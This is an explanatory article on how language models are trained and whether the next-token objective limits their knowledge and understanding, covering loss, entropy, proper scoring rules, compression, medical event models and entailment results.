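# Whether a single training objective limits what language models can know and judge

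## How language models are trained, and what it would mean for training to limit them

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. In the first and largest part of training, the model is scored by a single number, which depends only on how much probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Some critics conclude that these systems can learn only plausible wording, whereas people come to know and judge things out of curiosity, fear, ambition and many other motives. Others answer that a program can't predict text well without learning about what the text describes. The answer depends on the details of the training and on what "limit" means, since the word covers at least four different claims.

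### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words. Words in other languages are split more often, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. In their example, a model that is given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". To write, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

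A neural network computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in this calculation are called parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model has 405 billion of them. Before training, the parameters have random values, so the model's predictions are useless.

Training software feeds the network text and computes a single number, the loss, from the probability the network gave to each token that actually came next. The higher those probabilities, the lower the loss. The software then uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, adjusts each one a little in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of text. This method, called gradient descent, gradually reduces the loss but may never reach the lowest possible value. The loss is an example of an objective, the general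 term for any quantity that training pushes down or up.

### The stages of training

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token, or piece of text. Jurafsky and Martin compare this with a game that the engineer Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after a miss. In pretraining, each correction also changes the model's parameters. Researchers could have settled on a different objective. *The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of training objectives, recounts that in 2018 Google's BERT, which learned by filling in blanked-out words, beat the first GPT model on a standard test. Next-token prediction became the dominant objective after GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a large enough text generator needs no separate training for each task.

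*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model. The team trained the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion to improve its handling of long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and all the later stages together took about nine days.

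Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. When told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a plausible guess about what would follow such a line on a web page, because exercises often come in lists.

So developers next train the base model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a good response for it to imitate. This stage is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same next-token loss as before, but computed only on the response tokens.

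Reinforcement learning instead scores whole answers that the model writes, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings and can then score any answer. Training pushes the language model toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this training. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method well known in 2022, when people preferred its answers to those of much larger base models.

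The number in this stage measures which of two answers a judge preferred, and both may be poor. Jurafsky and Martin quote a pair from one preference data set on whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes," and the chosen one says that in the US all processed food in a bottle is called a smoothie. They note that training on such pairs still seems to help, as long as the chosen answer is the better of the two.

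The last stage replaces the human judge with a program. A mathematics problem has a known answer and a piece of code either passes its tests or fails them, so the reward is verifiable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives one developer's reason for preferring such rewards wherever possible, which is that they need no separate reward model, whose errors could swamp the signal. But an automatic check covers only what somebody programmed into it. In one exercise, the model must say whether the government made up the moon landing, and the check passes any response that contains "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe".

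Training methods vary considerably. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, each by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists. For tasks that no simple program can check, the company dropped the usual reward model and had the language model itself grade answers against written criteria.

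### Objective, data, architecture and contents

When a trained model fails at something, the objective is only one possible cause. Others are the data, the architecture (the layout and size of the network), and the contents (what that particular training run happened to leave in the parameters).

The next-token loss gives credit only for the word that actually occurred. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes one difference between models and human readers to this. When a sentence continues with the name of the town Tupelo, people expect some city, while training pushes a model to put its probability on the exact name. A loss with partial credit for similar words should produce vaguer, more human predictions from the same text and network. A small experiment in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*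 (2026) varied the objective and its feedback while using the same network design. One two-layer network learned to predict the next token, another learned to classify items with feedback on correctness, and a third did both. In the second layer, the third network's internal patterns correlated at 0.54 with the classifier's and at 0.27 with the predictor's. Two layers is tiny by current standards, but the result shows that the objective can affect a network's internal patterns.

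Some limits come from the training data rather than the objective. Developers often filter toxic pages out of the pretraining text, and Jurafsky and Martin report that the resulting models are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. The filtering removes examples of toxicity but leaves the objective unchanged.

A network's size, one part of its architecture, apparently limits how many facts it can store well before it limits how well it can understand text it is given. The two sizes of *DeepSeek-V4* share a design and were trained on nearly the same amount of text, 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, but the larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and the smaller 284 billion. Before any post-training, the larger correctly answered 55.2% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, and the smaller 30.1%. On DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage supplied with the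 question, they scored 88.7 and 88.6.

What a model learns can fall short even when its training objective, data and size all look adequate. *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, compares two models that learned from sequences, only one of which ended up with a sound picture of what had produced them. Researchers trained that model on the moves of legal Othello games and could then read the state of the board from its internal activity. The other model learned from taxi routes and predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

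### Knowledge and understanding

Whether the taxi model "understood" the city depends on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of real measurements. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time, and ignores air friction. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. Someone who equates understanding with test performance will favour LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about what is inside the program will favour EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

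Accounts of the second sort are called model-based. Ability-based accounts define understanding by behaviour, but they need not count LOOK-UP as understanding, since a fairer test would include times missing from its table, which LOOK-UP cannot answer. Some philosophers also require that the system got its ability through the right causal contact with the thing understood, or that it has conscious experience. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a definition that draws on several of these accounts: a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to its target and supports reliable prediction.

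Philosophers usually take knowledge to involve true belief, and whether language models have beliefs is in dispute. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by speaking of representations with the same content instead of beliefs. Along these lines, a model knows a fact if its parameters hold the information in a form that lets it answer differently worded questions correctly without looking the fact up. It understands a subject if it represents how the parts depend on one another well enough to work out what would happen in cases absent from its training. Neither definition requires experience or a particular history, so a critic who thinks those are essential can grant that a model understands in this sense and still deny that it understands as people do.

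Test scores are evidence of a language model's knowledge and judgment, but they don't prove that it has or lacks either. A model can score well because it has seen similar questions, or score badly even though it has knowledge that a different prompt would bring out.

### Four senses of "limit"

The most serious claim is that a model could get the best possible score without having the knowledge. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance under one wording of a question, and gives no rain a 60% chance under another. A bettor could sell the model a bet on each outcome at those prices, collecting 1.30 and paying out 1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss for the model a Dutch book. The next-token training loss scores each context separately, so it doesn't penalize contradictions between contexts. According to a theorem in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), no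 amount of data or scale fixes this, and only an extra term in the objective that compares contexts can.

A weaker claim is that training fails to find the knowledge even though it would improve the score, or at least not worsen it. The taxi model seems to be an example. A correct street map would have let it predict at least as well as a map with impossible streets, but gradient descent didn't produce one. Other data, a different network or a longer run might fix this kind of failure, but they could not fix the one in the rain example.

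Language models sometimes have knowledge they don't use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the base model as knowing a great deal and able to do "almost nothing with it on command". An early GPT model given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" continued in English about a dog crossing a road. Instruction tuning fixes this kind of failure with a small fraction of the data used in pretraining. That is too little to teach a language from scratch, so the model had presumably already learned French.

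If a model needs trillions of tokens to learn what a child picks up in a few years, its training is inefficient, but the model can still learn it. The first phase of Olmo 3's training used 5.5 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 40,000 years to read at 250 tokens a minute, day and night. The inefficiency also depends on what the model is learning. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* cites a shared research task in which models learned robust generalisations about language from human-scale amounts of text.

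### The critics' argument

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest recent statement of the case that training a model to predict cannot make it able to know or judge. They divide human judgement into seven stages and find a gap between people and language models at each. Some of these gaps have little to do with the training objective. Their "grounding" fault, that models start from text while people start from perception and contact with other people, concerns data. Their "parsing" fault concerns how software splits text into tokens. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, holds that there is far more to intelligence than language. His objection also concerns data, since it would apply to models trained on text under many different objectives.

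The part of the case that does concern the objective needs four premises.

1. Language models learn from one objective.
2. That objective scores plausibility, not truth or understanding.
3. A learner acquires only what its objective scores.
4. Human judgement needs several motives, which one number cannot carry.

If all four hold, language models cannot acquire human knowledge and judgement, however large they grow.

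Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge post-training but keep to the first premise. They treat human feedback as more of the same kind of training, an external reward that adjusts statistical tendencies and gives the model no aims of its own. On the second premise, they write that a model distinguishes more likely continuations from less likely ones, but never true from false. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reaches a similar view with a different argument. It argues that models learn the system of language, which reflects a culture, which reflects the world, but that neither the culture nor the world necessarily constrains what the language can express.

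Much of the argument depends on the third premise, which gets the least support. The critics use it to infer, from what the software optimises in training, that the trained model has no means of "forming, holding, or revising beliefs". The fourth premise rests on their view that emotion, self-preservation, reputation and moral commitment influence people's judgements, and that people can lose their livelihoods and friendships through their mistakes, while a model loses nothing through its own.

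Those who argue that a single training objective limits language models believe the limit would remain even with more scale, and even if every answer were accurate. Accurate answers alone therefore can't refute their claim, so testing it depends heavily on evidence about what goes on inside the models.

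## What the next-token loss rewards

The critics' second premise, that the objective scores plausibility and not truth, can be checked directly against the objective's formula, which is short.

### The formula

The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the earlier example, a model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "your", which had a probability of 0.15, the loss is 1.90. The loss is zero when the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

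Pretraining minimises the average of this quantity. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the expected loss of a model q on documents of n tokens as

L(q) = −E [ (1/n) · Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives it based on the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all n positions. E is the average over the training distribution, which describes how likely each text is to occur in the source of the training data. Developers have only a finite sample of that source, so they average over the sample instead.

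Scoring a model on each token in turn amounts to scoring it on the whole document. By the chain rule of probability, a document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives the sequence a probability of 0.01, and the three losses (0.69, 1.61 and 2.30) add up to −ln 0.01. So a clue on the first page of a novel that makes a name on the last page predictable lowers the loss of any model able to use it.

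The qualifier "able to use it" matters because the equivalence ignores the work of computing the probabilities. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily produce true sentences of this form by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the product, because the product comes before the primes in the sentence, and nobody knows how to factor very large numbers efficiently.

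### Entropy and divergence

Even a perfect model would have some loss, since nobody can fully predict what people will write. This minimum loss is the entropy of the training distribution p, written H(p), which is the average of −log p(x) over texts x drawn from p. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.056 nats.

The avoidable part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to the model, written D(p‖q). It is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)), again over texts drawn from p, and measures the extra loss from predicting with q when the true probabilities are p. Since −log q(x) equals −log p(x) plus log(p(x)/q(x)), taking averages gives

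expected loss on a whole document = H(p) + D(p‖q)

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to describe what training does. The model does not affect H(p), so every reduction in expected loss is a reduction in divergence.

The divergence is never negative because ln z is at most z − 1. The average of ln(q/p) is therefore at most the sum of p·(q/p − 1), which equals the total of q minus the total of p and can't exceed zero. The divergence is zero only when q and p are the same, so the loss is lowest when the model gives every continuation exactly its frequency in the training distribution. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) treats this optimum as the best that language modelling can achieve, and adds that real models fall short of it because of limited data, limited networks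 and imperfect optimisation.

### Why exaggeration doesn't pay

The same mathematics came up earlier in weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and her penalty is the probability she gave to the outcome that did not happen. Her expected penalty is 0.42 if she honestly forecasts 70%, but only 0.30 if she forecasts 100%, so she does better by claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

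A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. In their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 proposed squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score, which is the next-token loss, is also strictly proper, as I. J. Good showed in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. "Honest" applies only loosely to a network, which has no private opinion that its output could misstate. For a language model, propriety just means that the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so rounding 70% up to 100%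 increases the loss.

The logarithmic score has a practical advantage over Brier's score, which depends on the probability of every possible outcome. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. The logarithmic score needs only the probability of the text that occurred, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) identifies it as the only strictly proper score with this property. The paper makes other scores usable by applying them to one token at a time.

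All strictly proper scores agree on the best forecast, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. For an event that happens 10% of the time, the Brier score ranks a forecaster who always says 0.1% above one who always says 40%, because 0.1% is off by fewer percentage points. The logarithmic score reverses that ranking because it heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that happens. Since every real language model is imperfect, the choice of the logarithmic score somewhat influences which errors training removes first.

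### Shannon's guessing game and compression

Measuring knowledge of a language by prediction is older than language models. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), used the guessing game mentioned earlier to estimate the entropy of English, character by character, with an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. In one run the player guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, mostly missing at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version the player kept guessing each character until correct and needed one guess for 79 of 102 characters.

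Shannon noticed that an identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the entire passage from the list of guess counts alone. Most of the counts are ones, so the list takes much less space than the text. Shannon used such counts to estimate the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who knows the previous 100 characters, compared with about 4.75 bits for characters chosen at random. *The Objective Wars* points out that Shannon used prediction only to measure entropy, not to train anything.

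Software can replace the twin with a second copy of the model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains the method, arithmetic coding, with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first letter. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the range from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that range by the probabilities for the second letter, keeps the part for "I", from 0.09 to 0.36, and repeats the process for the remaining letters. A binary number that picks out the final range identifies the whole string, and "AIXI" needs only seven digits. More probable texts end in wider ranges, which take fewer digits to identify. Apart from rounding, the number of digits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, so the loss in bits is the length of the compressed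 file.

Current models compress English very well. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on newly published text. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the larger models in its main comparison, could reduce news to 7.46% of its original size and English fiction to between 9% and 10%. The news figure is about 0.6 bits per character, at the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison with Shannon is rough because the models also had to predict capitals and punctuation, but could see far more than 100 characters.

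Shannon thought that the entropy levelled off at around 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's game with four language models. At 100 characters the results lay within Shannon's bounds, but on web text the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. The loss on poems seemed to level off sooner. So a model can lower its loss on ordinary prose by keeping track of what happened several pages earlier.

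These file sizes leave out the model itself, which the recipient also needs. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the total was fourteen times larger than the original once they counted the model's parameters. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has found a short description of its data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) restates the equivalence between loss and code length, but notes that the wider theory linking prediction and compression doesn't yet give guarantees for concrete large language models.

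### The capital of Australia

To see what matching the frequencies involves, suppose that the phrase "The capital of Australia is" appears in the training data equally often on reference pages and in forum posts. The next word is "Canberra" 95% of the time on reference pages and 45% of the time in forum posts, and otherwise it is "Sydney". The table gives the average loss, in nats, of four possible models.

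| Probability of "Canberra" | Reference pages | Forum posts | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% everywhere | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% everywhere | 0.399 | 0.823 | 0.611 |
| 95% on reference pages, 45% in forum posts | 0.199 | 0.688 | 0.443 |
| 99% everywhere | 0.240 | 2.537 | 1.389 |

A model that can't distinguish the two sources gets its lowest loss by predicting 70%, the overall frequency. Recognising the source lowers the loss by another 0.168 nats. The training data doesn't have to label the source, because spelling, layout and tone may reveal it. So the loss rewards a model for distinguishing kinds of source, which here also means distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones.

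But the loss doesn't reward a model for correcting unreliable sources. In forum posts, the best prediction still gives "Sydney" a probability of 55%. The model that puts almost all its probability on the right answer everywhere has the highest loss in the table, more than three times that of the model that recognises its sources.

Experiments with real text suggest that information about sources helps training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters learned faster when each document began with its web address. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source. But supplying the source can also make a model worse at inferring it. In an experiment with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*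 (2025) found that models trained with such labels were worse at recognising hidden features of a text from a short prompt, though not from a long one.

There is some evidence that finished models also rank sources by quality. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), the models' behaviour implied a ranking of sources that closely matched the researchers' own judgement. Post-training may have contributed to this match, so the result is weaker evidence about the next-token loss.

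### One number and its gradient

The next-token loss is an average over separate predictions, one for each training token, and each prediction has its own right answer. Critics often stress that training comes down to one number, which describes the loss correctly but gives a poor idea of what changes the model. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in Scheibner and colleagues' experiment, has 1.23 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens.

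Gradient descent uses the gradient of the average loss. The gradient has one slope for each parameter, so every batch of text produces 1.23 billion slopes for this model. A learner that received only the loss would have to find out by trial and error which parameters to change and in which direction.

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that occurred. OLMo 2 has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so a single prediction yields 100,278 corrections, which raise the score of the token that occurred and lower all the others. Backpropagation then uses calculus to turn these corrections into adjustments to the network's parameters.

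Averaging the loss also hides when a model learns each skill. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) start from the fact that a small change in the loss is approximately a sum with one term per parameter. Each term is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter times the distance the parameter moved. They trained a network of 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and grouped the output digits by how the loss on each had changed over time. This separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. Even in the best group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry.

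When Kangaslahti and colleagues instead split each change in loss by the direction the parameters had moved, they found groups in which up to 97% did. About a third of these groups improved suddenly after the overall loss had flattened. A model of 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for grammatical constructions. Both networks are tiny, and the method takes a lot of computation to scale up, but a smooth loss curve clearly can hide many separate pieces of learning.

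Every component of the gradient is still computed from the same average loss, so anything that doesn't affect the loss leaves the gradient unchanged too.

### What the loss ignores

The next-token loss has no term for truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours it anyway. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. Krestnikov compared the probability the model gave the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong ones the problem generator could produce. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability.

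With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was between 43% and 49% at every size, which Krestnikov attributes to slight differences in length and counts as no preference. With another kind of false rule, however, the correct share reached 56% in the largest of these models. Krestnikov had suspected that models favor the truth when errors are harder to compress, but two experiments designed to confirm this did not. Training seems to give truth at most a modest advantage over random mistakes, and often none over systematic ones such as "Sydney".

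The loss also doesn't depend on how much an error matters. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 nats, whether the token was "large" when the model's top prediction was "big" or "5" when its top prediction was "50" in a drug dose. In a long document, a single serious error may barely change the average loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a wide class of transformers, the network design behind most language models. If such a model copies ever longer strings of one pattern with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero. The paper demonstrates this with a string of zeros and a string of zeros that ends in a one. The model gets the last digit of the second string wrong, but that error adds less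 to the average loss as the string gets longer.

A less accurate model can have the lower loss. Suppose two models answer a series of questions, each with two possible answers. The first is right 90% of the time and always 99.9% confident, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. The second is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, for an average loss of 0.50 nats. Someone who needs to know how far to trust an answer may well prefer the second model, even though it gets fewer answers right.

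Finally, the loss doesn't depend on what happens after someone uses an answer. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the model receives the actual next token whatever it predicted. If a web page recommends a dangerous dose, the loss is lowest for a model that predicts the dose as printed. Harm to a reader affects training only if someone writes about it, and then only as more text to predict.

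### The second premise

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are therefore right that the next-token loss doesn't score truth, but "plausibility" is too weak a word for what it does score. "Canberra" and "Sydney" both make plausible sentences, and a model that gave each of them 50% would never write an implausible one, but its loss would be far from the minimum. The loss depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the frequencies in each context, so anything that improves the match lowers the loss, including knowledge of facts and of who gets them right.

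So the second premise holds for the target of pretraining, which is the frequency of text. But a model may still need to learn about the world to get close to that target, because what people write depends partly on what is true. In the example, the word in reference pages is "Canberra" 95% of the time because Canberra is the capital.

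## How much a good predictor of text has to know

Much of what people write records events. A writer can record an event without being able to foresee it, but a model has to be able to foresee the event to predict the record. The main argument that predicting text demands knowledge of the world rests on this difference.

### The case-history argument

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that a model predicting a medical report has a harder task than the doctor writing it. In its example, a patient became confused and began to shake on the third day in hospital, and the report continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor has the laboratory result and copies it down, but the model has to divide its probability between "elevated" and "normal" using only the earlier part of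 the report.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (AGI Friday newsletter, 2026) extends the idea to a new disease that no doctor understands. The doctors just write down that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. Their records can contain a pattern that none of them has noticed. Suppose a quarter of coughing patients work with bats, and 90% of those patients develop a fever, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall rate is then 30%. A model that gives every patient a 30% chance has an average loss of 0.61 nats on the word that reports the outcome, while a model that takes the patient's job into account has an average loss of 0.33 nats.

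The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument earlier, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He writes that predicting a text may require more intelligence than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also spend hours or days on some texts, while a network has a fixed number of steps to predict each token. A pupil who believes that 7 times 8 is 54 writes "54" without effort, but a good predictor has to work out which mistake this pupil is likely to make.

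Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the same claim in a 2023 interview: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" (quoted in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, The New Atlantis).

Yudkowsky also calls it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. Several readers disputed this in the comments. Being human has no fixed ceiling either, since more intelligent people are better at it. Knowing how hard a perfect score is also doesn't help much in predicting what score a particular system will reach. These objections don't rule out a narrower claim, that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, because a model that predicts text as well as a person could still lower its loss by predicting better.

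But knowledge lowers the loss only if it helps predict the text at hand. If nothing earlier in the report gives evidence about the patient's ammonia level, the best prediction is how often each result occurs among similar patients, and a deeper knowledge of the liver won't improve it.

The loss also rewards learning many things that nobody wants. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, an essay critical of this kind of training, imagines a model that learns from every recorded game of chess. It would learn to play both well and badly, and to use the King's Indian Defence more in games from the 1960s than in games from the 1990s. The records fill several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish fits in three or four megabytes. This is a good argument that prediction is an inefficient way to learn chess, particularly for a network of limited size, but the model would still learn good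 chess, as the essay grants.

### Models of real medical records

Two research groups have trained models on data similar to the imagined case histories. Their models predict coded medical events instead of words, but learn in much the same way as language models.

In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained the Comet models, which have up to a billion parameters, on the records of 118 million patients to predict the next diagnosis, prescription, test result or stretch of time. To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, Comet generates many possible futures for that patient and counts how many contain a stroke. On 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models built for each task separately, without any training on the particular task. Versions with a lower training loss made better clinical predictions. However, while the largest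 version did better than its rivals on most complications of type 2 diabetes, it did worse on every diagnosis tested in patients with high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why.

The second model, Delphi-2M, has only 2.2 million parameters. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict more than 1,000 diseases, using data from about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. When they compared a person about to be diagnosed with someone of the same sex and similar age who was not, the model gave the first person a higher risk 76% of the time on average, and 70% of the time for diagnoses ten years ahead. It was about as accurate as standard risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but worse than a single blood marker, HbA1c, for diabetes. The model's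 input contained no blood tests, so this failure comes from the data and not from the training objective.

Both studies show that a model can learn the course of many diseases from an objective that doesn't target any particular disease. They don't show that prediction can uncover medical knowledge that nobody has, because neither study compared its model with doctors' forecasts.

### Recovering logic from probabilities

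Text frequencies also depend on what sentences mean. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that, under certain assumptions about speakers, anyone who knew the exact probabilities of texts could work out which sentences entail which.

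Their simplest proof assumes speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe true. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one or two, and a speaker can say only "John has no cats", "John has a cat" or "John has two cats". A speaker who has just said "John has two cats" is equally likely to repeat it or to add "John has a cat", because anyone with two cats has a cat. A speaker who has said "John has a cat" repeats it with probability 5/6 and adds "John has two cats" with probability 1/6, because John may have just one. In general, x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as the text "x x".

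Real people don't pick true sentences at random. A second proof assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x y) / p(x, end) = p(y y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops there. The left side compares how often speakers add y after x with how often they stop after x. The right side does the same for saying y twice. The two are equal only if y adds as little after x as it does after itself, which is nothing.

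The proof concerns exact probabilities, which are impractical to get by counting sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counts could reveal entailment between four-word sentences given about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but a low average loss doesn't guarantee that its estimates are accurate enough to reveal entailment. The formula depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row, which is so rare that a model can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

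Merrill, Wu and colleagues tested the formula on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). Its score separated entailed sentences from others well above chance on four general collections of sentence pairs, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. The theory assumes that people avoid saying what already follows from earlier sentences, but the models gave such sentences higher probabilities. This may be because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows, for example when they summarise or explain. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, compared with at most about 0.005% for speakers who always avoid redundancy.

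Researchers discovered which direction of the test worked only after running it, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, and the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". Still, models with lower loss usually scored better on the general collections, as did one model later in its training. Lower loss apparently comes with more information about entailment, even if the 2022 theory was wrong about how people reveal it.

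### From a detectable flaw to a lower loss

Entailment is one property of text, and Cao and Vempala prove a result that covers a wide range of properties at once. It uses distinguishers. A distinguisher is any program that takes a document up to some point, together with the next k tokens, and outputs yes or no. It might check whether a sum is wrong or a bracket is missing. Many tests of models' correctness, factuality or logical coherence are distinguishers.

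A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. If a program that looks for arithmetic errors flags 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.1.

Anyone with this program could improve the model by multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−0.1), about 0.905, and then scaling all the probabilities up so that they again add up to 1. The flagged share of the model's output falls from 12% to 11%. Because 98% of real continuations are unflagged, the real text becomes more probable on average, and the loss on each block of k tokens falls by 0.0095 nats. Overlapping blocks would interfere with one another, so the method corrects only blocks that lie end to end, starting at the point where the program works best.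 Cao and Vempala prove that an advantage of α always allows a reduction of at least α²/4k in the loss per token.

They then show that a network only slightly larger than the original can compute the corrected probabilities. Their proof is about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a working memory forward. The larger network contains the original, the distinguisher and a second copy of the working memory, which it uses to try out possible continuations.

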